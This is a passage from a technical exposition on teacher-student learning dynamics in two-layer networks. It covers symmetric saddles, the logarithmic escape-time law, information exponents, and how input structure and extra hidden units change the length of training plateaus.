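While the weights are small, the terms with products of lengths are negligible, so each unit moves as if the other were absent, in the direction that increases its own correlation with the teacher. For $\alpha=90$ degrees, the sum $h(\theta_{i1})+h(\theta_{i2})$ is 0.318 for a unit perpendicular to both teacher vectors, 0.659 for a unit along one of them, and 0.755 for a unit along the bisector. Even a unit that starts exactly along a teacher vector therefore turns away from it, toward the bisector. Tian (2017),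 in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, had already noticed this in a computed trajectory that started in the direction of the correct solution but still went by way of the average.

Li and colleagues proved that the bisector is the unique best direction for every angle up to about 127.5 degrees. Above that angle it is not even a local optimum, so the first stage must go differently. For more teacher units, they proved that if every pair of teacher vectors has the same angle, of at most 90 degrees, the correlation is greatest when all student units point along the average of the teacher vectors, whatever the number of student units. The initial collapse therefore also happens in networks with more than two units. Unlike the argument from the Hermite expansion, this result is not limited to small overlaps.

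The turn is very fast. The direction $\hat w_i=w_i/r_i$ of a student unit changes as

$$\frac{d\hat w_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{2\pi r_i}\,P_i\big[(\pi-\theta_{i1})\,w^*_1+(\pi-\theta_{i2})\,w^*_2-(\pi-\gamma)\,w_k\big],$$

where $w_k$ is the other student vector and $P_i$ removes the component along $w_i$. If a unit points along $w^*_1$, the projection removes the pull of $w^*_1$ and leaves that of $w^*_2$. With a length of 0.001 and $\alpha=90$ degrees, the unit turns at 250 radians per unit of time, while its length grows at a rate of at most 1. The whole turn takes a time proportional to the initial length. The repulsion from the other unit, the term with $w_k$, is present from the beginning, but it is too small to matter while $w_k$ is short.

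### Growth to the saddle

Once both units lie on the bisector, only their lengths change:

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=r_s-\frac{r_1+r_2}{2},\qquad r_s=2h(\alpha/2).$$

Both lengths grow at the same rate, so their difference stays constant and their sum approaches $2r_s$. From a very small start the sum is $2r_s(1-e^{-t})$. For $\alpha=90$ degrees it tends to 1.511, and the loss is

$$L=0.0885+0.571\,e^{-2t}.$$

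By $t=3$ the loss is 0.090, and the student is on the plateau. Its error has fallen by about 87 percent, although its hidden units have not specialised at all. The tied erf student with two units had 3.5 percent of its initial error left, compared with 13 percent here, because an erf unit is closer to linear.

The two units need not have equal lengths at this point. ReLU units of lengths 0.5 and 1.011 on the bisector produce the same output as two units of length 0.755, so the symmetric saddle is the midpoint of a line of saddles. Li and colleagues proved that the flow comes arbitrarily close to the midpoint within a time that does not depend on $d$, provided that the initial vectors are short enough, their lengths are comparable, and neither points almost opposite to the bisector. Small Gaussian initial weights meet the last two conditions with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially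 fast in $d$.

### Why the units separate

At the saddle, the student's output is $1.511\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_+\cdot x)$. For an input of length 1 along the bisector, this is 1.511, slightly above the label of 1.414. For one along $u_-$ or $-u_-$, the output is 0 and the label is 0.707, so the student's output is too low on both sides of the bisector. Tilting the units in opposite directions adds output on both sides without changing $w_1+w_2$, which determines the student's linear part.

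To see how the interaction enters, let $\delta_i$ be a small displacement of unit $i$ from the saddle along $u_-$. To first order,

$$\frac{d\delta_1}{dt}=\Big(\mu-\frac12\Big)\delta_1-\frac12\,\delta_2,\qquad \mu=\frac{2\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi r_s},$$

and the same holds with the units exchanged. The teacher contributes $\mu$. The term $-\frac12\delta_1$ comes from the unit's own squared length in the loss, and $-\frac12\delta_2$ is the interaction. If both units tilt the same way, these two terms add up and the tilt decays at the rate $1-\mu$. If they tilt in opposite ways, the terms cancel and the tilt grows at the rate $\mu$. At $\alpha=60$ degrees $\mu$ is 0.36, so a tilted unit would return to the bisector if the other stayed there. Only the two moving apart together can escape.

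The same calculation for all directions gives the eigenvalues of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so directions with negative eigenvalues are unstable. The numbers in brackets are for 90 degrees.

| Direction of displacement | Both units move the same way | The units move in opposite ways |
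|---|---|---|
| Along the bisector $u_+$ | 1 | 0 |
| Along $u_-$ | $1-\mu$ (0.404) | $-\mu$ (−0.596) |
| Perpendicular to the teacher plane, $d-2$ directions | $1-\mu/2$ (0.702) | $-\mu/2$ (−0.298) |

The zero in the table corresponds to moving along the line of saddles, where one unit lengthens as the other shortens. All the unstable directions are in the last column. One is the useful split along $u_-$. The other $d-2$ are splits out of the teacher plane, which bring neither unit closer to one teacher vector than to the other.

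The useful split grows twice as fast because it receives two contributions from the teacher. The teacher's part of the force on unit $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\big[(\pi-\theta_{i1})\,w^*_1+(\pi-\theta_{i2})\,w^*_2+(\sin\theta_{i1}+\sin\theta_{i2})\,\hat w_i\big].$$

The last term points along the unit's own vector, so it enlarges any sideways displacement, in or out of the plane, at the rate $\mu/2$. The first two terms add to this growth only when the unit tilts within the plane. If it tilts by $\delta$ towards $w^*_1$, the angle $\theta_{i1}$ falls by $\delta/r_s$ and $\theta_{i2}$ rises by the same amount. The pull of $w^*_1$ then strengthens and the pull of $w^*_2$ weakens, which adds another $\mu/2$ to the growth rate. A tilt out of the plane keeps the two angles equal, and no teacher vector has a component in that direction, so this second contribution is absent.

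The angle between the teacher vectors affects both the height of the plateau and the speed of escape. The formulas give:

| $\alpha$ | Summed length at the saddle | Loss at zero weights | Loss at the saddle | Splitting rate $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.936 | 0.940 | 0.0038 | 0.170 |
| 60° | 1.762 | 0.804 | 0.0286 | 0.361 |
| 90° | 1.511 | 0.659 | 0.0885 | 0.596 |

Similar teacher units are hard to distinguish. When the angle between them is 30 degrees, the average accounts for 99.6 percent of the initial loss, and the separation grows less than a third as fast as it does at 90 degrees.

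### Where the flow can end

Instability at one saddle does not guarantee that the units find the teacher vectors, since they could get stuck elsewhere. The theorem of Li and colleagues that all stationary points except the perfect solutions are saddles rests on a complete list of these points. Up to an exchange of the student units, the list is short:

| Position of the student vectors | Loss at 90° |
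|---|---|
| Both against the bisector, summed length 0.097 | 0.657 |
| Both along the bisector, summed length 1.511 | 0.0885 |
| One along the bisector with length 1.511, one against it with length 0.097 | 0.0862 |
| Both 29° from the bisector on opposite sides of the teacher plane, each of length 0.847 | 0.0736 |
| One on each teacher vector | 0 |

Each of the first four has at least one negative Hessian eigenvalue, so the loss has no *spurious* minimum, meaning one where the loss is above its lowest possible value. Tian conjectured this in 2017. His argument relied on an inequality he checked numerically, and it covered only cases where the student vectors are both inside or both outside the cone between the teacher vectors. The conjecture remains open for obtuse angles. The classification leaves out students with a zero vector because the loss is not differentiable there.

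A second theorem covers the whole trajectory. For almost every pair of initial vectors, large or small, neither student vector reaches zero in finite time, and the two converge to different teacher vectors. The exceptions, such as starts with $w_1=w_2$, have zero volume in the space of initial weights. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

The fourth row of the table shows why time is a separate problem. Units that separate in directions outside the teacher plane reduce the loss only from 0.0885 to 0.0736 and then arrive at another saddle. This can happen in high dimension. If each initial weight has standard deviation $\sigma$, the units initially differ by about $\sigma$ along $u_-$, but by about $\sigma\sqrt d$ out of the plane. The difference along $u_-$ has to grow faster to overtake the out-of-plane difference. When the difference along $u_-$ has grown by a factor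 $G$, the out-of-plane difference has grown by at most about $\sqrt G$. At escape, $G$ is about $1/\sigma$, so the out-of-plane difference is of order $\sqrt{\sigma d}$, which is small only if $\sigma$ is well below $1/d$.

### How long the escape takes

Let $D$ be the difference between the student units along $u_-$ and $r$ their mean length. Near the bisector, $D$ grows at the relative rate $\mu r_s/r$, while $r$ grows at the absolute rate $r_s-r$. As long as $r$ is well below $r_s$, this makes $D$ proportional to $r^\mu$. Since $\mu$ is less than 1, $D$ grows proportionally more slowly than $r$, so the units become more alike in direction even as the distance between them increases. Once $r$ has reached $r_s$, $D$ grows exponentially at rate $\mu$.

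Write $r_0$ for the initial mean length and $D_0$ for the initial difference. Growth to the saddle raises the difference to about $D_0r_0^{-\mu}$, and exponential growth from there takes a time proportional to the logarithm of what is missing. The escape time is therefore

$$T=\frac1\mu\log\frac{r_0^{\mu}}{D_0}+\text{a bounded error},$$

where $T$ is the moment at which the student vectors reach a fixed small distance from the bisector. Li and colleagues proved this with an error bound that does not depend on $d$, under the following conditions on the start:

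- The two initial lengths are comparable, and $r_0\sqrt d\,\big(1+\log(\sqrt d/r_0)+\log d\big)$ is small.
- $D_0$ is at least of the order of $r_0/\sqrt d$, the typical size of one weight.
- Both student vectors have a positive component along the bisector.
- Their components along $u_-$ have opposite signs.

For Gaussian initial weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, $r_0$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and $D_0$ about $\sigma$. The formula becomes

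$$T=\Big(\frac1\mu-1\Big)\log\frac1\sigma+\frac12\log d+\text{a bounded error}.$$

At 90 degrees, a tenfold increase in $d$ adds 1.15 units of time, and a tenfold reduction of $\sigma$ adds 1.56. With $\sigma$ fixed, $D_0$ is the same for every $d$, but the student's initial vectors are longer when $d$ is larger. Longer vectors need less growth to reach the saddle, so $D$ grows less on the way there. If the initial length is fixed instead, a larger $d$ makes $D_0$ smaller, and the coefficient of $\log d$ becomes $1/(2\mu)$, or 0.84 at 90 degrees.

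For $d=1000$, $\sigma=10^{-6}$ and $\alpha=90$ degrees, a rough calculation that ignores constant factors from the first turn gives $D=0.1$ at about $t=9$. By then, the loss has been within 2 percent of its plateau value since $t=3$.

Li and colleagues also simulated the flow from random Gaussian weights with $\sigma=10^{-4}$, at several dimensions and angles, with five runs for each setting. They recorded when the student vectors first reached a distance of 0.1 from the bisector and when they came within 0.05 of a perfect solution. The time to reach the first threshold grew linearly with $\log d$, with reported fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55 against a prediction of 0.5. The interval between the two times hardly changed with $d$. A larger input dimension therefore lengthens the plateau but not the final descent, in which each unit moves to its own teacher vector. These runs used unrestricted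 random starts, so they suggest that the logarithmic growth holds under broader conditions than the theorem assumes.

### Cases without a proof

The theorem on the escape time covers at most one in eight random starts, because its conditions on signs exclude the rest. The proof uses the fact that if the two units' components along $u_-$ start with opposite signs, they keep opposite signs throughout training, so the difference between the units cannot vanish on the way to the saddle. If the signs are equal, the proof does not rule this out. Proving an escape time that holds with high probability for random initial weights is still an open problem.

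The theorem also requires very small initial weights, with $\sigma$ well below $1/d$. At $d=1000$, this means the student vectors must start much shorter than 0.03. Initial weights of the usual size have $\sigma$ of order $1/\sqrt d$ on the present scale, which makes the student vectors about as long as the teacher's. With these weights, convergence from almost every start still holds, but with no bound on how long it takes.

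Less is known about networks with more units. Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient descent balances features*, proved that gradient descent reaches zero loss for any fixed numbers of ReLU student and teacher units, at a rate of $T^{-3}$ after $T$ steps. Their analysis begins after *weak recovery*, when the student units already overlap clearly with the teacher vectors, so it does not cover the collapse and the split. The absence of spurious minima also does not carry over to more units. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a spurious minimum for a teacher with three units in a plane. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious minima exist for 6 to 20 perpendicular teacher units.

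## What sets the length of the plateau

The logarithm in the escape time of two ReLU units appears wherever a small difference between hidden units grows exponentially away from a tie, including in networks with other activation functions or more hidden units. The plateau's length then depends on the growth rate and the initial size of the difference.

### The logarithmic law

Let $\delta$ measure the asymmetry of the student, for example the amount by which one overlap in a row of $R$ exceeds the average of that row. Close to the symmetric saddle, the overlap equations are linear in small deviations, so $d\delta/dt=\lambda\delta$ and $\delta(t)=\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$. The plateau ends when $\delta$ reaches some fixed size $\delta_c$, after

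$$T=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\delta_c}{\delta_0}.$$

Random initial weights of ordinary size give $\delta_0$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, and therefore

$$T=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\log d+\text{a constant}.$$

Since $t$ counts examples per input component, the student needs about $(d/2\lambda)\log d$ examples to leave the plateau.

For erf units with $K=M$, an orthonormal teacher and a small learning rate, the growth rate follows from the equation for $R$. Add a small $r_{im}$ to each entry of $R$ at the saddle, with every row and every column of $r$ summing to zero, so that some overlaps grow at the expense of others. The tied student vectors point along the sum of the teacher vectors, and the added parts are perpendicular to that sum, so $Q$ does not change to first order. In the equation for $R$, most of the first-order terms cancel because of the fixed-point condition. What remains is $dr_{im}/dt=\lambda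 r_{im}$ with

$$\lambda=\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{R}{\big(2(1+Q)-R^2\big)^{3/2}}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{K}{(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}}.$$

The rate is $0.066\,\eta$ for two hidden units, $0.046\,\eta$ for three and $0.015\,\eta$ for ten. When student and teacher widen together, it falls roughly as $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of hidden units.

In Saad and Solla's example with three units and $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.0046. If the initial asymmetry is $10^{-12}$, the logarithm is 27.6 and the escape takes roughly 6,000 examples per input component. With ordinary random weights and 784 inputs, the initial asymmetry is about 0.036, so the logarithm is 3.3 and the escape takes about 700 examples per component. An initial asymmetry more than ten billion times larger shortens the plateau only by a factor of eight.

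Michael Biehl, Peter Riegler and Christian Wöhler derived a law of this form heuristically in 1996. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, state it as

$$T=\tau\Big(D-\tfrac12\log\sigma_J^2+\tfrac12\log d\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the escape time constant, $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the student's initial weights and $D$ is a constant of order one. With $\tau=1/\lambda$ this agrees with the derivation, because the initial overlaps with the teacher have a standard deviation of $\sigma_J/\sqrt d$. The formula describes the escape from one saddle. Biehl and his co-authors also found numerically that training can pass through several plateaus, depending on the widths and the learning rate.

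The length of the plateau grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the initial asymmetry, but some later papers misstate this. Zhou and colleagues relate the duration to "the inverse of the logarithm" of the asymmetry at the start. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, call it inversely proportional to the logarithm of the variance of the initial overlaps. Taken literally, both wordings would make the plateau vanish as the start becomes more symmetric. The escape time is also inversely proportional to the learning rate, although Richert and colleagues call it proportional. Their own finding that a smaller effective learning rate prolongs the plateau requires the inverse relation.

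The gap between the plateau's loss and the current loss grows as $e^{2t/\tau}$, not as $e^{t/\tau}$, the rate Worschech and Rosenow use. The asymmetry grows as $e^{t/\tau}$, and because the gradient is zero at the saddle, the loss changes with the square of the asymmetry. When the asymmetry has reached a tenth of its final size, the loss has fallen by only about a hundredth of its total drop. This is why the loss curve looks flat for so long and then bends suddenly, even though the units separate at a steady relative rate throughout.

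### Why an infinite input dimension hides the escape

If $\delta_0=0$, then $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$ is zero at every later time. This is why a randomly initialised student never specialises under the infinite-$d$ equations.

The result is correct in the limit but misleading for any real network, because $\log d$ grows so slowly that going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles it. Theorists therefore add the missing asymmetry explicitly. For networks with quadratic activation, *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) starts the equations from small random overlaps that imitate the fluctuations of a finite simulation. The estimated escape time then accounts for most of the training time, since the final descent is much shorter.

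### Similar teacher units

Teacher units that resemble each other give the student less reason to separate. Inoue and colleagues calculated the effect for two erf student units and two erf teacher units of length 1 at an angle $\alpha$. Close to the saddle, the angle between the student vectors grows at the relative rate

$$\lambda=\frac{4\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{\sin^2\alpha}{(3-\cos\alpha)^{1/2}(5+\cos\alpha)^{3/2}},$$

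which at 90 degrees equals the rate derived above for $K=2$.

| Angle between teacher vectors | Growth rate | Time constant relative to 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | $0.066\,\eta$ | 1 |
| 60° | $0.047\,\eta$ | 1.4 |
| 30° | $0.015\,\eta$ | 4.3 |
| 10° | $0.0018\,\eta$ | 36 |

For smooth student units, the rate falls with the square of the angle between the teacher units when that angle is small. For the two ReLU units it falls only in proportion to the angle, so nearly parallel teacher units delay smooth student units more than ReLU units.

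Inoue and colleagues also measured the plateaus in numerical solutions of the overlap equations, counting as plateau any time when the logarithm of the loss fell by less than 0.0005 per unit of time. The measured length grew roughly as $\alpha^{-3}$. The rate at the saddle accounts for $\alpha^{-2}$. The third power was fitted rather than derived, and it depends on where the threshold places the start and end of the plateau. Simulations with 1000 inputs and unrestricted random starts agreed well with the equations.

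### Natural gradient

The escape is slow partly because of how gradient descent measures distance. When two units are nearly identical, moving them apart hardly changes the student's output because the changes in their contributions nearly cancel, so the gradient in that direction is small. *Natural gradient descent* multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each small change of the weights alters the output, so it takes large steps in directions where the output is insensitive.

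For the same pair of erf units, Inoue and colleagues found that the angle $\varphi$ between the student vectors then obeys, near the saddle and at a small learning rate,

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=\frac{2\eta}{\varphi}\tan^2\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The speed grows without limit as $\varphi$ shrinks, so the saddle repels the student. Solving the equation gives $\varphi^2=\varphi_0^2+4\eta t\tan^2(\alpha/2)$. The time to reach a given angle therefore has a finite limit as $\varphi_0$ goes to zero, and it no longer depends on the logarithm of the initial asymmetry. Extending the formula to $\varphi=\alpha$ gives a time of about $1/\eta$ for any small $\alpha$. This fits the numerical solutions, which showed almost no plateau and nearly identical loss curves for all teacher correlations.

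The result holds only if $\eta$ is small compared with the student's initial overlap with the teacher. For random weights that overlap is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so a student with many inputs may need smaller steps to avoid the plateau. Natural gradient also requires the input distribution to compute the Fisher matrix. This matrix has as many rows as the network has weights, and it becomes singular at an exact tie. For Gaussian inputs there is an efficient formula for the inverse, and adaptive methods approximate the inverse without needing the distribution.

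### The input distribution

Everything so far assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions. The simplest change is to scale them all down. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, solved the overlap equations for inputs of variance $s$ and found that smaller inputs make the plateau longer and lower. As $s$ shrinks, the plateau's length grows faster than $1/s$, which is exactly the factor by which a linear network would slow down.

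The formulas for erf units show how strong the effect is. For two student units and two perpendicular teacher units,

$$\frac1\lambda=\frac{\pi}{4\eta}\,\frac{(s+2)^{1/2}(3s+2)^{3/2}}{s^3}.$$

Reducing the input variance from 1 to 0.1 makes this time constant about 260 times longer, while the loss on the plateau falls from 0.0116 to 0.00006. Small inputs stay within the nearly straight middle part of the erf curve, so the average feature explains almost all of the teacher's output, and little remains to distinguish the teacher units.

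This makes it harder to tell whether plateaus occur on real data. Training curves on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, show no obvious plateau, but Yoshida and Okada point out that a very long and very low plateau would look like the end of training. A student stuck there could have a small error and still have tied hidden units.

Real inputs also vary much more in some directions than in others. The variances along the principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, often fall off as a power law. Worschech and Rosenow gave the inputs $L$ distinct eigenvalues proportional to $1/l^{1+\beta}$ for $l=1,\dots,L$, each equally frequent, and kept the average variance at 1. If the teacher vectors have no overlap under this covariance, the escape rate is proportional to the average squared eigenvalue. With $\beta=1$, the escape is 1.36 times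 faster for two distinct eigenvalues than for equal eigenvalues, and 4.5 times faster for ten. For large $L$, the rate grows in proportion to $L$. In simulations with 1024 inputs and two hidden units each in the student and teacher, the plateau became shorter as $L$ increased and finally disappeared.

The student escapes the plateau sooner but converges more slowly afterwards. The high-variance directions separate the units early, but the student must still learn the low-variance directions, so the error eventually decays as a power law, $t^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$, instead of exponentially. The plateau's height and length also vary more between random draws of the weights, because with a power-law spectrum, random teacher vectors can keep sizeable overlaps under the covariance even when $d$ is large.

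Both studies use Gaussian inputs. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption in its *hidden manifold model*. Each input starts as a vector of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers. A fixed matrix maps this vector to $d$ components, and a nonlinear function then transforms each component. The teacher computes the label from the original $D$ numbers, so the label depends on the input's position on a curved surface of dimension $D$. Estimates of this dimension are about 14 for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and 35 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, which have 3072 input values.

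The inputs in this model are correlated and not Gaussian, but the weighted sums that enter the student and teacher units become jointly Gaussian when $d$ and $D$ grow in proportion, provided that the student's weights do not align too closely with the fixed matrix. This gives closed equations for online SGD. The hidden units specialise in the solutions of these equations as they do with independent Gaussian inputs, so specialisation does not require unstructured inputs. The length of the plateau depends on the structure of the inputs, but none of these results predicts it for a particular image data set.

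### When the signal itself is weak

The logarithmic law assumes that the student has reached the symmetric saddle, which it can do quickly if the target has a linear part. Targets without a linear part cause a different kind of plateau, in which the student has not even learned the average.

Consider a single student unit whose vector keeps the length $\sqrt d$, and labels that depend on one direction with information exponent $k$. The leading term of the correlation between student and label is proportional to $R^k$, so the gradient signal is proportional to $R^{k-1}$. The noise in a step lengthens the student's vector, and restoring its length shrinks $R$ slightly. On average, one example changes the overlap by

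$$\Delta R=\frac{\eta}{d}\,c\,R^{k-1}-\frac{\eta^2}{2d}\,v\,R,$$

where $c$ measures the strength of the degree-$k$ part and $v$ is the variance of the noise. A large $\eta$ lets the second term win, and a small one wastes examples. The best choice is $\eta=cR^{k-2}/v$, which gives

$$\frac{dR}{dn}=\frac{c^2}{2vd}\,R^{2k-3}.$$

Starting from $R=1/\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed for a sizeable overlap is

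| Information exponent $k$ | Examples needed, up to constants | For $d=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d$ | $10^3$ |
| 2 | $d\log d$ | $7\times10^3$ |
| 3 | $d^2$ | $10^6$ |
| 4 | $d^3$ | $10^9$ |

For $k\ge3$ the integral is $n\approx v\,d^{k-1}/\big((k-2)c^2\big)$. Almost all of these examples are needed for the first small increase in the overlap $R$, because $R$ grows faster as it gets larger. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved the corresponding result in 2021. As Zhou and colleagues summarise it, online SGD needs on the order of $d^{\max(1,k-1)}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to escape the region around a random start.

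*Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) balances signal against noise in the same way. In its simulations with as many latent features as input dimensions, the time to reach an overlap of 0.7 grew as $d^2/\log d$. The formula for $k=3$ gives this growth if the unit learns the feature closest to its random start, because the largest of $d$ random overlaps is about $\sqrt{\log d/d}$, compared with about $1/\sqrt d$ for a typical one.

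A weak signal and a tie between units are separate causes of delay, but they meet in the cubic part of an erf unit. Suppose a student unit has overlap $R+r_m$ with teacher unit $m$, where the $r_m$ sum to zero. Through the cubic terms, its correlation with the whole teacher is proportional to

$$\sum_m(R+r_m)^3=KR^3+3R\sum_m r_m^2+\sum_m r_m^3.$$

If $R$ were zero, only the last sum would remain. Each $r_m$ would then grow in proportion to $r_m^2$, and the student would need of order $d^2$ examples. Once the student has learned the average, the middle term dominates and each $r_m$ grows in proportion to itself. This is why the growth rate $\lambda$ derived above contains a factor $R$. The collapse onto the average feature ties the units together, but it also makes each $r_m$ grow exponentially.

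### Several directions and the leap exponent

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues generalised the information exponent to targets with several directions. The student may learn these directions one after another, and each one learned can make the next easier. The size of each step is the lowest degree, counting only unlearned directions, of any term in the target's Hermite expansion that contains an unlearned direction. The *leap exponent* is the largest step the student has to take to learn all the directions.

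Three targets in the Gaussian variables $z_1,z_2,z_3$ illustrate the definition:

| Target | Steps | Leap exponent |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| $z_1+z_1z_2z_3$ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| $z_1z_2z_3$ | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the product $z_1z_2z_3$ has degree 3, but only two factors remain unlearned once the student has learned $z_1$. The third target has no such intermediate step. The largest leap sets how long training stays near a saddle, and substituting this leap for $k$ in the growth law gives the corresponding number of examples.

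A teacher with two equal units at a right angle has leap exponent 2, because the lowest-degree term in its output that depends on the difference between the teacher vectors has degree 2. Learning a target with leap exponent 2 takes on the order of $d\log d$ examples, which agrees with the logarithmic law for the symmetric saddle.

These exponents depend on both the target and the input distribution. Zhou and colleagues cite results that correlations between the latent variables behind the inputs can speed up learning by lowering the effective information exponent, and that an input covariance with one dominant direction can also speed it up. A count of $d^2$ or $d^3$ for independent Gaussian inputs may therefore be too pessimistic for structured data.

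### Using examples more than once

The counts above also depend on every example being new. Yatin Dandi, Luca Arnaboldi and their co-authors showed in two papers from 2024 that reusing examples lets a two-layer network learn directions with an information exponent above 2 that online SGD finds only slowly.

Two successive steps on one example show how this is possible. Suppose that the student's output is still negligible, so that the error is approximately the label $y$. The first step changes the unit's weighted sum $a$ on that example to about $a+\eta g'(a)y$. The second step is then proportional to

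$$g'\big(a+\eta g'(a)y\big)\,y\approx g'(a)\,y+\eta\,g''(a)\,g'(a)\,y^2 .$$

The last term contains the square of the label, which can have a lower information exponent than the label itself. For $y=\mathrm{He}_3(z)$, for instance,

$$y^2=\mathrm{He}_6(z)+9\,\mathrm{He}_4(z)+18\,\mathrm{He}_2(z)+6,$$

so the exponent falls from 3 to 2. If the activation function passes this part on, the growth law gives of order $d\log d$ examples instead of $d^2$. In online SGD the second example is independent of the first, and the squared label does not arise in this way.

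The relevant measure under reuse is thus closer to the lowest exponent that some transformation of the label can reach, which Alex Damian and colleagues introduced in 2024 as the *generative exponent*. We don't know whether a similarly simple number predicts when hidden units specialise. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues still listed specialisation under reuse as a problem for future work.

### The saddle at zero weights

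A third kind of plateau appears when all layers learn and all start from small weights. The student's output is then close to zero, and so is the gradient, because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle. A soft committee machine does not have this plateau, because its second-layer weights are fixed and do not shrink the error signal passed back to the first layer.

Suppose that $r$ layers start at a small size $s=\varepsilon$ and the others at size one. The gradient of a small layer contains the product of the other $r-1$ small layers, so up to constants $ds/dt=\Gamma s^{r-1}$. Here $\Gamma=\|\mathbb E[yx]\|$ is the strength of the linear correlation between label and input. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the escape times of smooth deep networks under gradient flow follow this simple equation:

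| Number of small layers $r$ | Escape time, up to constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1/\Gamma$ |
| 2 | $(1/\Gamma)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| 3 or more | $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}/\Gamma$ |

Layers that start at normal size affect only the constants in the plateau's length, whatever the total depth. For ReLU networks in which all layers start small, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, also found that the length depends logarithmically on the initial scale of the weights with two layers and as a power law with more.

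The table resembles the one for information exponents because both growth laws contain a power of a small quantity. Here the small quantity is the size of the weights rather than their overlap with the teacher, and the power comes from the number of layers rather than the target. The theorem requires $\Gamma>0$, which for Gaussian inputs and a target with one direction means information exponent 1. A target without a linear part would add a further delay.

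Escape from zero weights does not separate the hidden units. Rawal and DeWeese proved that with a single output, the overlaps with all teacher units grow together in fixed proportions set by the teacher and the input covariance. For a teacher with equal units and isotropic inputs, this common direction is the average feature, so the student leaves the zero-weight saddle towards the symmetric saddle. The loss curve of a two-layer network trained from small weights can have two plateaus. The first is at the initial loss, and its length depends on $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The second is at the loss of the average solution, and its length depends on both $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and $\log d$. Smaller initial weights lengthen both plateaus because they also make the initial differences between the units smaller.

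## How extra hidden units change escape times and traps

Most of the escape rates so far are for students with as many hidden units as their teachers. For erf units with a perpendicular teacher and a small learning rate, the same calculation also works with extra student units. The growth rate has the same formula in terms of $Q$ and $R$, which now take Saad and Solla's values for unequal widths. For a two-unit teacher, the rate is $0.066\,\eta$ with two student units, $0.038\,\eta$ with four and $0.020\,\eta$ with eight. With more tied units, their vectors are shorter and the overlap $R$, on which the growth rate depends, is smaller. At the same learning rate, the eight-unit student's asymmetry therefore takes more than three times as long to grow by the same factor as the two-unit student's.

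### Escape times at equal and at adjusted learning rates

A larger learning rate might make up for this delay, but it also makes the steps noisier, so the comparison depends on how the network scales its output. Richert and colleagues multiply the student's sum by $\sqrt M/K$ and the teacher's by $1/\sqrt M$, so a wider student can match the teacher with weight vectors of the same length as before. With this scaling, the symmetric saddle has $Q=1/(2M-1)$ and $R=1/\sqrt{M(2M-1)}$ and the plateau has the same height for every $K$. However, each unit's gradient contains a factor $1/K$, so the growth rate is $1/K$ times the earlier rate for a student and teacher with $M$ units each.

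At a fixed learning rate, the plateau's length is thus proportional to $K$, as Richert and colleagues also found in numerical solutions for a two-unit teacher. When they increased $\eta$ in proportion to $K$, the loss curves for different widths coincided. This adjustment does not make training noisier, because the relative size of the noise in a network with this kind of scaling depends on $\eta/K$. The plateau is longer at fixed $\eta$ because the effective steps are smaller.

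Bocchi and colleagues, in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, reached a similar result for a different kind of plateau. Their units square the weighted sum, and each network averages over its units:

$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)^2,\qquad f^*(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\Big(\frac{w^*_m\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)^2 .$$

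A square has no linear part, so nothing pulls the student units towards the average of the teacher vectors. The student first adjusts the lengths of its vectors until every $Q_{kk}$ equals $K/(K+2)$. It then stays on a plateau where its units are almost perpendicular to the teacher units and to one another. Near this plateau each overlap grows independently of the others:

$$\frac{dR_{im}}{dt}=\frac{8\eta}{KM}\,R_{im}.$$

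This rate applies to a squared error without the factor one half. Since the student units do not interact at this stage, extra units cannot help one another to escape. If the initial overlaps have standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the average relative fall in the loss is

$$\frac{L(0)-L(t)}{L(0)}=\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\frac1M+\frac1{K+2}}\Big(e^{16\eta t/(KM)}-1\Big).$$

The exponent contains 16 and not 8 because the loss depends on the squares of the overlaps. Take a teacher with three units and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the typical overlap for 10,000 inputs. Extending the formula to the point where the loss has halved gives these times:

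| $M=3$ | $K=3$ | $K=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of an overlap, same $\eta$ | $0.89\,\eta$ | $0.44\,\eta$ |
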